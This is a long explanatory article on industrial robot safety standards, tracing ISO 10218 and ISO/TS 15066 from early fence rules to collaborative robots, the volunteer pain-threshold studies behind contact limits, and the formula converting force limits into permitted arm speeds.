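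Japan's ordinance specified what an employer had to do in each situation, and its duties were binding from the start. An American employer had to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards and guard its machines, but could choose how. It could follow R15.06 or protect its workers another way, but it risked a citation if an inspector found the protection inadequate.

The factory that Helander and Karwan studied for their report showed the weakness of this freedom. Its robots welded steel frames for computer cabinets, and operators worked close to the arm to clean the welding tip about 30 times a day. The plant had no safety gates, floor mats or lockout procedures, and the painted outline of the robot's range on the floor had faded. A specific rule would at least have given the company a list of things to install.

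It is less clear that Japan's rule would have saved the Michigan operator. The Japanese notice accepted ropes or chains with warning signs, provided the employer made sure workers knew the rule, and a rail with an interlocked gate was arguably stronger. His week of training was also longer than the 13 hours Japan required for inspection work. The voluntary American guidance on barriers was stricter than the binding Japanese rule, since OSHA's 1987 guidelines called for a fence that nobody could get through, over, under or around.

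The American arrangement was also easier to change. The trade association and ANSI adopted the ISO provisions for collaborative applications in the 2012 edition of R15.06 without needing an amendment to any federal regulation. In Japan, employers had to wait until the labour ministry changed its interpretation of the fence rule the following year. But removing a fence under the new edition did not give American employers legal immunity, because they still had a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards.

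## ISO 10218 in 1992, 2006 and 2011: the first permission to share a workspace

The collaborative provisions in the 2012 American standard came from ISO 10218, whose first edition had ruled out collaboration. That edition, *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992), based accident prevention on two principles. First, nobody should be in the safeguarded space, the area the safeguards enclose, while the robot runs automatically. Second, the hazards should be gone or at least smaller before anyone goes in to teach the arm or check its program.

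### What the 1992 edition assumed

The drafters told designers to let workers do as many tasks as possible from outside. They saw a need for workers to approach a powered robot only in "some exceptional circumstances", yet a page earlier they wrote that many installations would require close approach for teaching, maintenance and fault-finding. These tasks were everyday work for programmers and repair staff.

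These workers had much the same protection as under the American standard of 1986, including the limit of 250 mm per second. ISO set this as a maximum, because an acceptable speed also depends on the robot's force and the layout of the cell. Testing a program at a higher speed required a deliberate step, such as turning a key. ISO also required a way to move the arm in an emergency, which would have helped the colleagues who struggled to free the Michigan operator.

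Some programmers taught a robot by holding its arm and leading it through its path. For these robots, ISO required a way to switch off the power safely during programming, so that a person did not have to hold the arm while its motors were powered. Because nobody was in the robot's workspace during production, the drafters had little reason to consider how hard a robot might press on a person.

### Why the revision came in two parts

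An ISO working group began meeting in 2001 to revise the standard. According to *Safety of Industrial Robots* (Fryman and Matthias, 2012), robot controls had gained so many new functions by then that the old text was no longer adequate. Jeff Fryman directed standards at the Robotic Industries Association, the American trade association, and Björn Matthias worked for ABB. The group started from the 1999 American standard, which was stricter than ISO's 1992 edition. In Robotics Online's *Robot Safety Changes Ahead* (2006), Fryman warned buyers that a robot built to the 1992 edition would not meet the American minimum.

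The 1992 edition covered the robot and the complete robot system in one document. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2011) explains that the working group separated them because the hazards vary with the use. A maker can control how reliably an arm stops, but usually doesn't know whether it will carry a suction cup or a cutting tool, or how close it will stand to a wall. Part 1 therefore sets requirements for the maker, and Part 2 for the integrator, who knows the tool and the layout. Japan's ordinance had placed all the duties on the employer, but neither part is addressed to employers. Fryman's *Robot Safety Standard to be Revised* (2010) explains that the American committee added its own requirements for users when it adopted the text.

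The division made sense, but ISO published Part 1 in June 2006 and Part 2 only in July 2011. For five years, arm makers had international rules for collaborative features, but integrators had none for using them. Fryman called Part 1 "half the guidance", which overstated its coverage, since it matched only one of the fourteen clauses in the American standard. In Europe, an arm built to Part 1 could be presumed to meet the law, but only within the scope of Part 1, which did not cover the cell around the arm.

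Fryman (2008), in *New RIA Technical Report on Robot Safety*, wrote that the delay in finishing Part 2 affected anyone who wanted to use the new optional features. His association published a stopgap report that drew on the unfinished Part 2, and in it assured integrators that they could install the new robots.

### 150 newtons and 80 watts

ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006), the first edition of Part 1, has a clause on "collaborative operation", an older term for a collaborative application. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, summarise its conditions. An arm that shares its space with people must meet at least one of three limits:

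- A speed of no more than 0.25 metres per second at the tool or at the flange that holds it
- A dynamic power of no more than 80 W
- A static force of no more than 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kg

These limits aren't equivalent. Like an arm with Japan's exempt 80 W motors, a slow arm within the power limit can still push with more than twice the permitted 150 newtons. An arm that meets only the speed limit has no cap on its force, so if the summary is right, a large robot could qualify just by moving slowly.

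The origin of the two contact figures is unclear. Fryman and Matthias recount the standard's history without deriving either one. Japan had exempted machines with motors of up to 80 W since 1983, and the ISO group included experts from Asia, so the committee may have borrowed the power limit from Japan. The matching number is the only evidence for this, and Japan's limit applies to single motors while ISO's applies to the whole arm. There is no likely source for the 150-newton figure.

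Haddadin and colleagues at the German aerospace centre (DLR) thought the limits were too restrictive and "too undifferentiated". They had crash-tested DLR's lightweight research arm, the LWR III, with a car-industry dummy at the German automobile club's test centre. Every injury index fell in the lowest quarter of the "very low" band. They then struck a simplified dummy head with three industrial robots, the largest weighing 2,350 kg. Even at 3.7 metres per second, the head injury index for that robot corresponded to only a 3.6% chance of serious injury.

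This result holds for impacts in which the head is free to move away. Once a robot is much heavier than the head, extra weight adds little to the blow, so speed matters most. The result also depends on the index, which car makers use to judge how violently a head accelerates. The forces in the tests were high enough to break facial bones, and Haddadin and colleagues concluded that such indices are a poor measure of robot injuries.

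Clamping contact was far worse. They simulated each robot striking a trapped person at 2 metres per second and braking as hard as it could:

| Robot | Robot's weight | Force on a trapped upper jaw | Compression of a trapped chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LWR III | light research arm | 1,200 N | 14 mm |
| KUKA KR3 | 54 kg | 2,200 N | 31 mm |
| KUKA KR6 | 235 kg | 5,100 N | 66 mm |
| KUKA KR500 | 2,350 kg | 23,600 N | 228 mm |

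The upper jaw breaks at about 660 newtons, so even the lightest arm would break it at this speed, though not at 1 metre per second. Moving slowly doesn't always prevent a fracture. When an arm is almost straight, its joints act like a toggle clamp, and a little effort can produce a very large force at the tip. The researchers calculated that an LWR III within about 27 cm of full stretch could break a trapped jaw while moving slowly enough to meet the 2006 speed limit.

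The force limit also took no account of the tool's shape. Haddadin and colleagues cite forensic research in which a knife penetrated bare skin at an average of 76.5 newtons, about half the permitted force. Their paper therefore supports the criticism that the 2006 limits slowed light, blunt arms more than a free impact required while still allowing some dangerous machines.

Different parts of the body also tolerate very different loads, so no single force limit could fit them all. In 2009 the research institute of the German accident insurers published provisional limits for clamping force in 15 body regions (BGIA 2009). They range from 35 newtons at the front of the neck to 220 newtons at the thigh and knee, and nine of them are below 150 newtons.

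### What the 2011 edition put in their place

The 2011 edition dropped both figures. According to slides on the Japanese labour ministry's website, limits on the force or power of the robot's drives were to be replaced by limits on the load on the body's tissue and the speed of the impact. The new limits would go into ISO/TS 15066, which was not yet ready.

An integrator who wanted to allow contact in 2011 therefore had to determine the permissible force through a risk assessment. The Robotic Industries Association's *New ISO Robot Safety Standards Published!* defends this general approach on the grounds that every cell is different and no standard can prescribe safeguards for all of them. The association doesn't apply this argument to the 150 newtons or the 80 W, but the argument fits them well. ISO had already required risk assessment in 1992, to choose safeguards for people who had to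 enter the cell. By 2011, it could also justify letting a person stay there during production.

In 2011 ISO defined the collaborative workspace as an area inside the safeguarded space where a robot and a human can work at the same time during production, which the 1992 edition had excluded. A robot designed for this workspace had to use at least one of the four methods for sharing a space, according to EWI's *Understanding Collaborative Robot Safety* (2018). One of those methods was leading the arm by hand, which had previously been only a way to program it.

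ISO allowed robots to work without a fence only if their controls were reliable. According to the Japanese slides, the basic requirement is performance level d, with a design in which a single fault cannot disable the safety function. Force limiting is exempt from this requirement if the arm is built too weak to exceed the limit. Part 2 also calls for 500 mm of clearance for a person to escape, or another form of protection where there is no room for it.

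American standards had once allowed "continuous attended operation", in which a person stayed with the running robot. The 1999 edition removed it because the committee considered it unsafe with the sensors of the day. The association attributes the idea's return to software that could reliably keep an arm within set boundaries. It also cites case studies in which such software saved about 30% of the floor space and $125,000 per system, though it represents the companies that sell robots.

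Some of what ISO permitted in 2011 was not ready for use. Fryman and Matthias thought that existing technology could support the monitored stop and hand guiding, but that speed and separation monitoring and power and force limiting still needed research and new products. Safety sensors could detect that something had entered a fixed zone, but not where a person was within it or which way they were moving. The biomechanical data on contact were "still very scant". Standards committees normally write down what experienced users already do, but Fryman and Matthias admit that this committee was developing the knowledge and the rules at the same time.

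### Arms that could feel a collision

Manufacturers were already selling arms meant for contact. Universal Robots, a Danish company, installed its first arms around 2008, two years after ISO's first collaborative clause and three years before Part 2. The basic safety function of a force-limited arm is to detect an unexpected load and stop. The LWR III did this by estimating the outside force on each joint. The KUKA KR3-SI, one of the industrial robots in the DLR tests, had a mounting between arm and tool that broke away and triggered an emergency stop when the force passed a threshold.

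Stopping on contact protects people much better from clamping than from a blow. Haddadin and colleagues found that no detection method that relies on contact is fast enough to soften a quick, hard impact, because the peak force has passed before the arm can react. Padding and slower movement do help. For a trapped head, setting the detection threshold at 5% of the arm's maximum joint torque shrank the dangerous zone near full stretch from 27 cm to about 2 cm, and a designer could keep the arm out of what remained.

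Universal Robots wrote in *New ISO Technical Specification Is Another Positive Step* (2016) that a "robot in itself is never safe", since the same arm could hold a blow torch one day and a soft suction cup the next. It wanted a separate risk assessment for each application. That left the integrator to answer the hardest question, how much force was acceptable, without an agreed limit.

German integrators could use the insurers' provisional limits, but BGIA had taken these from a literature survey and expected later research to change them. KAN (2010), the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, reported that a guide of this kind was already contributing to the international work. In the United States, Falco, Marvel and Norcross (2012), in *Collaborative Robotics*, were still evaluating proposed injury measures with a prototype device that imitated how different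 body parts yield under pressure. ISO did not publish its contact limits until about eight years after the first Universal Robots arms entered use.

### Whether the standard lagged behind the products

The manufacturer Universal Robots wrote that the 2011 edition had focused on traditional robots because collaborative ones were still new, and it welcomed the 2016 document as "long awaited". In 2006, Fryman had said that robots built to the new Part 1 would improve safety in a fairly traditional way, and that a real shift in safeguarding would come with a later generation, perhaps around 2010.

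Fryman and Matthias describe the sequence differently, saying that users interested in closer collaboration had found little safety guidance and had avoided even exploratory work "without backing in standards". KAN similarly credits the revision with creating collaborative robots as a new application. Both accounts come from people close to standardisation, and Fryman and Matthias do not say how many projects users abandoned. Universal Robots also had a commercial interest, since it sold robot arms.

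ISO first allowed people and robots to share a workspace in 2006, before the first Universal Robots installations, so the company did not have to wait for permission in principle. The agreed contact limits came later. Their absence didn't keep the arms off the market, but the first integrators had to defend a force limit of their own or borrow a provisional one. Japan is the best evidence that permission mattered, because Kawasaki was still unsure in 2013, seven years after ISO's change, whether people could work beside its larger robots.

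## The pain-threshold studies behind the contact limits

When ISO dropped its limits of 150 newtons and 80 watts in 2011, its committee still had to decide how hard a robot may press on or strike a worker. The same force hurts more through a narrow edge than through a broad pad, so the committee needed limits on both force and pressure (force per square centimetre of skin).

Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain that the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, up to the force limit. For a clamping contact at the thigh, ISO/TS 15066 allows 250 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²) and 220 N. If the pressure is even, the force limit applies once the contact area exceeds about 0.9 cm², which is smaller than a fingertip.

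### Why pain rather than injury

The German accident insurers intended their provisional 2009 limits to prevent serious injury, not pain. According to *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014), a report from the University of Mainz, the insurers required that a contact not cause a deep, bleeding wound, a fracture or other lasting damage to the skeleton. A robot that left a painful bruise could have met this criterion.

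The ISO committee based the limits on pain onset, the load at which pressure first becomes slightly painful, rather than on injury. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for the choice. Accurate data on mild injuries don't exist, and researchers can't ethically injure volunteers to collect them. Pain also starts at a lower load than injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone.

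These limits are meant for accidental contact. Muttray and colleagues stress that under ISO 10218 clamping remains an unwanted event, which integrators must make as unlikely as possible. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes low-level contacts as unpleasant events rather than injuries.

### One hundred volunteers in Mainz

The insurers paid for the experiment, according to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. From 2011 to 2014, Muttray and colleagues measured the pain thresholds of 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66. Of the 100, 57 were men and 40 worked in metalworking companies. The insurers also hoped to use the results to check their own earlier limits, as they explain in DGUV's *Development of an algometer test facility for research projects*.

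The researchers and the insurers chose 29 points on the body and discussed them with the German robot standards committee. They left out the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, the female breast because it is especially sensitive to pain, and the feet because workers wear safety shoes.

The insurers' research institute built an algometer, a device that presses on the body and records the load. Its plunger was a 14 by 14 mm square with rounded edges. The volunteer stood or sat in supports while the plunger's force rose by 5 N per second at most points and by 2 N per second at the jaw, temple and neck. When the pressure became just noticeably painful, the volunteer pushed a button and the plunger withdrew. The researchers did this three times at each point.

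A thin film with 184 sensor cells measured how the pressure spread across the plunger. In early trials a loose film creased, and the creases felt sharp to volunteers, who stopped too soon. The team then glued the film to a new plunger, but could not fit sensor cells on its corners, so they calculated the pressure there from neighbouring cells.

Pain thresholds varied greatly, mostly because of differences between volunteers. At the jaw muscle, the median threshold was 15 N, and the middle 80% of volunteers ranged from 9 to 26 N. At the pad of the forefinger, the median was 58 N and the middle 80% ranged from 35 to 102 N. Women had lower force thresholds than men at every point, while age made little difference.

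The committee set each limit at the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, the value that three quarters of the thresholds fall below. For the jaw muscle, the median pressure threshold was 66 N/cm² and the limit became 110 N/cm². For the forefinger pad, the median was 185 N/cm² and the limit became 270 N/cm². The name "pain onset" is therefore slightly misleading, since about three in four volunteers were already in pain at a load below the limit. Sparing nine in ten of them any pain at the jaw would have required a limit of 34 N/cm².

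In 12,047 measurements, only ten volunteers were bruised, with 16 small bruises in all on the pelvis, thigh or calf. Muttray and colleagues concluded that pain thresholds are a safe limit for clamping healthy people, but that the result doesn't readily apply to people who are ill. Their evidence is weaker for the ISO limits than for the thresholds. The plunger withdrew as soon as each volunteer felt pain, so most never experienced a load as high as the limit that ISO derived from the group.

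### Where each limit came from

Only some of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from this experiment. Behrens and Pliske describe most of the limits as provisional, because the committee had no complete set of verified values when it published the document.

| Limit | Where it came from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure in a clamping contact | Third quartile of the Mainz results | Measured on volunteers |
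| Force in a clamping contact | Estimates from the literature | Provisional |
| Pressure in an impact contact | Twice the clamping limit | Provisional, since the multiplier comes from the literature |
| Force in an impact contact | Twice the clamping limit | Provisional |

The insurers' accounts differ on where the force limits came from. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* credits the Mainz study with both force and pressure limits, but the insurers' 2015 sheet mentions only pressure values. The numbers support the 2015 version. ISO's force limit for the jaw muscle is 65 N, although nine in ten Mainz volunteers had felt pain there by 26 N. Some of that gap is expected because a small plunger hurts at a lower force than a blunt surface, and the force limits are for blunt surfaces.

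The force limits probably come more from the insurers' older list. ISO's limit for the thigh and knee is 220 N, the same value the insurers proposed in 2009. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), a report on a Korean trial, describes ISO's force values as based on the onset of injury. If that is right, the ISO document combines two standards of harm, because its pressure limits are based on slight pain while its force limits come partly from a rule that allowed bruises.

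The doubling for impacts is based on evidence that people tolerate a short blow better than a sustained squeeze. The Korean report traces the factor of two to experiments by Yamada and colleagues in 1997. The factor is a reasonable average, but no one had tested it at every one of ISO's body points.

### A crank, a pendulum and a refusal

The Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg set out to replace the provisional values with measurements. Behrens, a robotics engineer there, and Pliske, a trauma surgeon at the city's university, report three studies from 2015 to 2019, again funded by the insurers. The studies involved 112 people in five groups, and the team tested 28 of the 29 points.

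In the clamping tests, the team used the insurers' algometer but drove it with a hand crank for safety. The volunteer held a switch and pushed it further when the load began to hurt, which released the rod. In the impact tests, a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg struck the volunteer at up to 1.25 metres per second. The experimenter raised the speed in small steps until the volunteer said "stop". The true threshold lay somewhere between the last two blows, so the team used the midpoint.

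Each device carried either an aluminium block the size of the Mainz plunger or a foam-covered disc 30 mm across. Tests with the block gave the pressure limits, and tests with the disc gave the force limits. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles just before a blow.

The physicians had the arms and legs tested first because they withstand loads better. They allowed tests on the head and the rest of the trunk only after the results showed that pain came well before serious injury. They refused any test on the neck muscle, because nerves that control vital functions run close to it and a volunteer might lose consciousness and fall. The team instead estimated the neck limits by multiplying those for the jaw muscle by 1.1. The Mainz team had pressed on the neck, though slowly, so the two groups of doctors judged the same risk differently.

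The Fraunhofer results confirmed that blows hurt less than squeezes at the same force, but not by a constant factor. The ratio ran from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the forefinger. ISO's factor of two is therefore too generous for some parts of the body and too strict for others, as the force limits show:

| Body point | ISO limit, clamping | Behrens and Pliske, clamping | ISO limit, impact | Behrens and Pliske, impact |
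|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 110 N | 60 N | 220 N | 80 N |
| Pelvic bone | 180 N | 100 N | 360 N | 150 N |
| Thigh | 220 N | 160 N | 440 N | 220 N |
| Back of the hand | 140 N | 140 N | 280 N | 250 N |
| Forefinger pad | 140 N | 160 N | 280 N | 410 N |

The measured values are also third quartiles, so they can be compared with the Mainz values. ISO's estimates were quite good for the hand and stricter than necessary for the fingertip. For the abdomen, ISO allows a blow almost three times as hard as the one that hurt three quarters of the volunteers.

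Some of the difference comes from the set-up, because the Fraunhofer team strapped the volunteers' limbs in place, whereas a worker's arm can swing away from a robot. The 2024 Korean trial did not restrain its 37 volunteers, all men aged 19 to 32, who took blows to the upper arm and thigh from a pendulum of about 13 kg. Their pain thresholds were higher than those in the Fraunhofer study, but still below ISO's limits. A wedge-shaped striker also caused pain at a lower force than a rounded one, so the researchers doubted that one force limit per body part could cover robots of every shape.

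Women were again more sensitive at many points. In a later analysis, the Fraunhofer team found a difference between the sexes on most of the trunk, arms and legs, but not at the face or fingers, where the groups may have been too small to show one. The team then calculated limits for a workforce that is 70% male. Many factories have a similar mix, but a woman working in one is more likely than a man to be hurt by a contact at the limit.

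### The dispute over the Mainz pressures

To check its methods, the Fraunhofer team repeated the Mainz clamping test with a control group of 11 people. The two groups felt pain at similar forces, but the Mainz pressures were much higher at most points, especially where soft tissue covers the bone. Behrens and Pliske wrote that they did not believe the Mainz limits represent people's actual pain thresholds, and strongly recommended using their own values in future standards.

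Since the forces agreed, the volunteers were probably not the cause. The more likely cause is the calculation of pressure at the plunger's corners, where the film had no sensors. Muttray and colleagues found that most of the force passed through the corners and edges, particularly on soft tissue, and acknowledged that the calculation added scatter. The Fraunhofer team also had to estimate the pressure at the corners, but used a different method.

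Eleven people are too few to overturn a study of 100, but the Korean trials point the same way. Park and colleagues tested 90 men at 15 points with a plunger of nearly the same size. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 men in their twenties at all 29 points. Their volunteers marked the onset of pain and then let the device continue until they could bear no more. All the values below are third quartiles, in N/cm², for a clamping contact:

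| Body point | ISO limit (Mainz) | Behrens and Pliske | Park and colleagues | Han and colleagues, onset | Han and colleagues, most they could bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 124 | 61 | 292 |
| Jaw muscle | 110 | 30 | not tested | 23 | 118 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 40 | 91 | 39 | 167 |
| Thigh | 250 | 80 | 94 | 71 | 267 |
| Palm | 260 | 70 | 119 | 88 | 273 |
| Back of the hand | 190 | 180 | 234 | 148 | 668 |

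Park and colleagues' values were below ISO's limit at 14 of their 15 points, even though two features of their trial should have raised the values. All the volunteers were men, who generally have higher pain thresholds than women. The researchers also told them to stop when the pain reached 4 to 5 out of 10, which is past the just noticeable pain used as the threshold in Mainz.

ISO's limits for the jaw, thigh and palm are only slightly below the pressures that three quarters of the young men in the 2022 trial could not bear. If the pressure measurements are comparable, more than half of these men could not have tolerated a clamping contact at ISO's limit for the jaw. So the only limits in ISO/TS 15066 based on an experiment designed for the purpose are also in dispute, and the later evidence supports lowering most of them.

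### Whom the limits protect

Pain varies between people and in the same person from day to day. When a Mainz examiner retested the same people after a week or two, the men's pressure thresholds were about 20% higher on average, while the women's had barely changed. No choice of percentile removes this variation. A lower percentile would spare more people pain but require a slower robot. The committee's choice is defensible if the aim is to prevent injury, but not if a worker expects a touch at the limit to be painless.

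The volunteers also differ from the people who work beside robots. All the studies excluded people with relevant health problems, and the Korean trials included no women. Metalworkers in Mainz had higher thresholds than other volunteers at every point except the abdomen, though the difference was statistically clear at only six points. Muttray and colleagues thought people very sensitive to pain seldom choose such work. The Fraunhofer team found no significant difference between industrial workers and others, so there is little reason to set higher limits for factories on the assumption that their workers have higher pain thresholds.

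Robot engineers have objected that pain onset is too strict a limit. *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016), published in February 2016, the same month as the ISO document, reported the concern that robots would have to move slowly to keep the force of a collision under such a limit, which would make them less useful. Behrens wanted models that would predict bruises and swelling as well as pain. His team later estimated from early studies that these injuries begin at about three times the load at which pain starts.

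Han and colleagues proposed basing the limits on the most pain a person can bear, arguing that this would raise productivity at little risk. They had pressed all 29 points to that level and seen only minor bruising in a few volunteers, none of whom needed hospital treatment. Some still felt tenderness under pressure a day or two later, mostly at the base of the neck and the breastbone.

Their own definitions count against the proposal. They defined pain onset as a level after which a person would keep using the robot, and maximum bearable pain as one after which the person would avoid it. A volunteer could also end the test by alerting the experimenters, but a clamped worker may be unable to make the robot let go. Raising the limits only where measurements support it, as at the fingertips, would recover some speed without accepting strong pain.

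The existing limits look most lax for the head. ISO allows 130 N on a clamped temple, while the Fraunhofer team measured 70 N. For the jaw muscle, even a blow hurt most Fraunhofer volunteers at 50 N/cm², less than half the pressure ISO allows for a sustained squeeze. The neck limits are the least certain, because Fraunhofer's doctors considered the tests needed to verify them too dangerous. Fraunhofer estimates 60 N for a clamped neck, while ISO allows 150 N.

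Repeated contact is largely untested. In Mainz, bruises appeared only from the second round of measurements onwards, which suggests that an earlier squeeze can make the next one more harmful. The trials spaced out their clamping tests, and Park and colleagues gave volunteers ten minutes between measurements at the same point. No trial reproduced a shift in which a robot bumps the same forearm hundreds of times. An integrator who expects that kind of contact can't use the pain limits to justify it, because they come from experiments on occasional loads.

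## Power and force limiting: from a pain limit to a permitted speed

The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 are forces and pressures, which arise only once the robot touches somebody. An integrator has to decide beforehand how fast the arm may move, so the specification's annex includes a formula that converts a force limit into a speed. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adopted this method unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review that reconstructs the formula's derivation.

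### Two masses and a spring

The formula models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, and the body part is a mass m_H at rest. The spring is the body part's soft tissue, and its stiffness k is the force needed per unit of compression.

When they touch, the spring slows the robot and pushes the body part away. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, and at that moment both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so this common speed must be m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy that the two masses have lost by then has gone into the spring:

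E = ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

Engineers call μ the reduced mass, and it is always less than the lighter of the two masses. A spring under a force F stores the energy E = F²/(2k). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the speed gives the formula in the annex:

v = F/√(μk)

If the force limit doubles, so does the permitted speed. Stiffer tissue or a larger reduced mass lowers it.

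Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, note that the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which robot and body don't bounce apart. Real collisions involve some bounce, which has led to doubts about the formula. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary. The force peaks before the robot and body separate, so the peak doesn't depend on how they separate.

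Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reprint the annex values for the body. For the chest, the clamping limit is 140 N, which doubles to 280 N for an impact. The stiffness is 25 N/mm and the mass 40 kg. For the robot, the specification allows a simple rule: half the mass of all the moving parts, plus the load. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, put the moving parts of a UR10e, an arm made by Universal Robots, at about 30 kg, so m_R is 15 kg with nothing in the gripper. The calculation for a blow to the chest is then:

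- μ = 1/(1/40 + 1/15) = 10.9 kg
- k = 25 N/mm = 25,000 N/m
- v = 280/√(10.9 × 25,000) = 0.54 m/s

At this speed the robot would compress the chest by about 11 mm and put 1.6 joules into it.

The hand has the same force limit, but it is three times as stiff (75 N/mm) and has a mass of only 0.6 kg. The reduced mass is 0.58 kg, and the permitted speed is 1.35 m/s, two and a half times that for the chest, because the robot pushes a light hand aside before transferring much energy to it.

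The masses in the annex differ from the actual masses of the body parts. Zanella and colleagues explain that a forearm weighs about 1.4 kg but counts as 2 kg, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh weighs about 10 kg but counts as 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull a leg away.

### A hand against the table

The speed of 1.35 m/s is safe only if the hand can move. If the arm comes down on a hand lying on a table, the table holds the hand still, and the hand behaves as if its mass were infinite. The reduced mass is then the robot's full 15 kg instead of 0.58 kg.

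At 1.35 m/s the arm has nearly 14 joules of kinetic energy. A free hand absorbs about half a joule and is knocked away, while a trapped hand has to absorb all of it unless the arm stops itself. By the same formula, the force on the trapped hand would reach about 1,400 N, five times the impact limit. In tests on cadaver fingers, most of the bones broke at forces between about 1,000 and 2,100 N.

The force limit for a trapped hand is also lower, because ISO doubles the limit only for brief contact. With a limit of 140 N and an infinite hand mass, the permitted speed is 0.13 m/s, a tenth of the speed for a free hand. The table gives both speeds for several body parts, calculated from the annex values with m_R = 15 kg for the robot arm.

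| Body part | Clamping limit | Stiffness | Mass | Speed if free to move | Speed if trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Lower arm | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.20 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Thigh | 220 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.56 m/s | 0.25 m/s |

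The permitted speed for the face is so low partly because ISO doesn't double the face's limit for impacts. If the arm could hit someone in the face, the whole movement is limited to 0.13 m/s, which is a strong reason to keep the arm below head height.

The specification has no separate formula for a trapped body part. An integrator who uses the lower force limit but leaves the hand's mass at 0.6 kg gets a permitted speed of 0.67 m/s, which is five times too fast. Zanella and colleagues warn that the ISO method may underestimate the risk in such cases, and they find the largest errors for the neck, arms and hands, which are light.

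In a clamping contact, the motors can keep pressing after the impact for as long as the controller commands it, as happened with the hydraulic robot in Michigan. The formula covers only the energy of the moving arm, so the integrator also has to limit the motors' force.

### What the arm can sense, and how fast

A robot arm can detect contact from the torque (turning force) in its joints. The controller uses a model of the arm to calculate the torque that each joint should need for the planned movement. If a joint needs much more or less, something outside the arm is probably pushing on it. The KUKA LBR iiwa, one of two arms that Svarny and colleagues tested, has a torque sensor in every joint. Other robots estimate the torque from the motor current. *SafePR* (2025) used only joint angles and motor currents to detect contacts and distinguish collisions from clamping on a parallel robot, which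 has several arms joined to one platform.

An integrator can choose how much unexpected torque triggers a reaction. A low threshold stops the arm sooner but causes more false alarms, because friction and errors in the entered load also look like contact.

As DLR's crash tests had shown, the force of a hard blow peaks before the robot can react. In the spring model, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact for a free hand, about 22 for a hand trapped under a 15 kg robot arm, and about 33 for a free chest. In the tests by Svarny and colleagues, the UR10e's safety settings allowed it 300 milliseconds to stop.

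Their measurements show that a more sensitive setting does little to reduce the force of impact. They drove the UR10e and the KUKA arm down onto a device that imitates the stiffness of a hand, 934 times in total. Lowering the KUKA's torque threshold from 30 to 10 newton metres reduced the peak force by only about 5%. The UR10e's tool force setting was 120 N, but at 0.36 m/s it struck with about 280 N even in a favourable position. Power and force limiting therefore relies on a speed limit that applies before the robot touches anyone.

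After the peak, the UR10e bounced back from the device, so the force disappeared almost at once. The KUKA swung up and down against it for a while before settling. ISO allows 280 N on the back of the hand during the first half second and 140 N after that. Svarny and colleagues therefore suggested that the higher limit could apply to the UR10e, even though the device was fixed to a table, while the KUKA would have to meet the lower one.

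### Edges, corners and knives

An arm that meets the force limit can still exceed the pressure limit. Suppose a gripper edge 2 cm long and 1 mm wide presses on the back of a trapped hand with 100 N. The force is well below the limit of 140 N, but the contact area is only 0.2 cm², so the pressure is 500 N/cm², more than two and a half times the clamping limit of 190 N/cm². To meet the pressure limit, the force would have to stay below 38 N, and the permitted speed would fall from 0.13 m/s to less than 0.04 m/s. Rounding the edge so that it touches five times the area would bring the permitted speed back to 0.13 m/s.

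ISO's limits don't extend to sharp tools. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues note in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) that the limits apply to blunt contacts of about 1 cm² or more, and that integrators are advised to avoid contact with edges and corners. That advice is hard to follow when the robot drives screws or handles circuit boards.

A robot holding a knife is the extreme case. In *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) fitted DLR's 14 kg lightweight research arm with a scalpel, scissors, a screwdriver and two kinds of knife. They first tested it on a block of silicone at 0.25 m/s, the speed limit in the 2006 edition of ISO 10218. When the arm did not react to the collision, the kitchen knife went in 35 mm at a force of 220 N, which is below ISO's limit for a blow to the hand.

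Collision detection is more useful against a blade than against a blunt blow, because a blade takes time to go deep. At 0.25 m/s it takes at least 0.14 seconds to travel 35 mm, several times longer than the force on a trapped hand takes to peak. RobAid's *Are robots with knives around humans a good idea* reports that Haddadin held out his bare arm to demonstrate the system.

The same arm had scored "very low" on every injury index in DLR's crash tests, so an integrator who judged only the arm would miss the danger. ISO lists sharp edges, protrusions and the loss of a workpiece among the hazards to check. It also requires password protection for the safety settings and an identifier, such as a checksum, that shows any change to them, but a checksum on the speed limit won't detect a new gripper with sharper corners.

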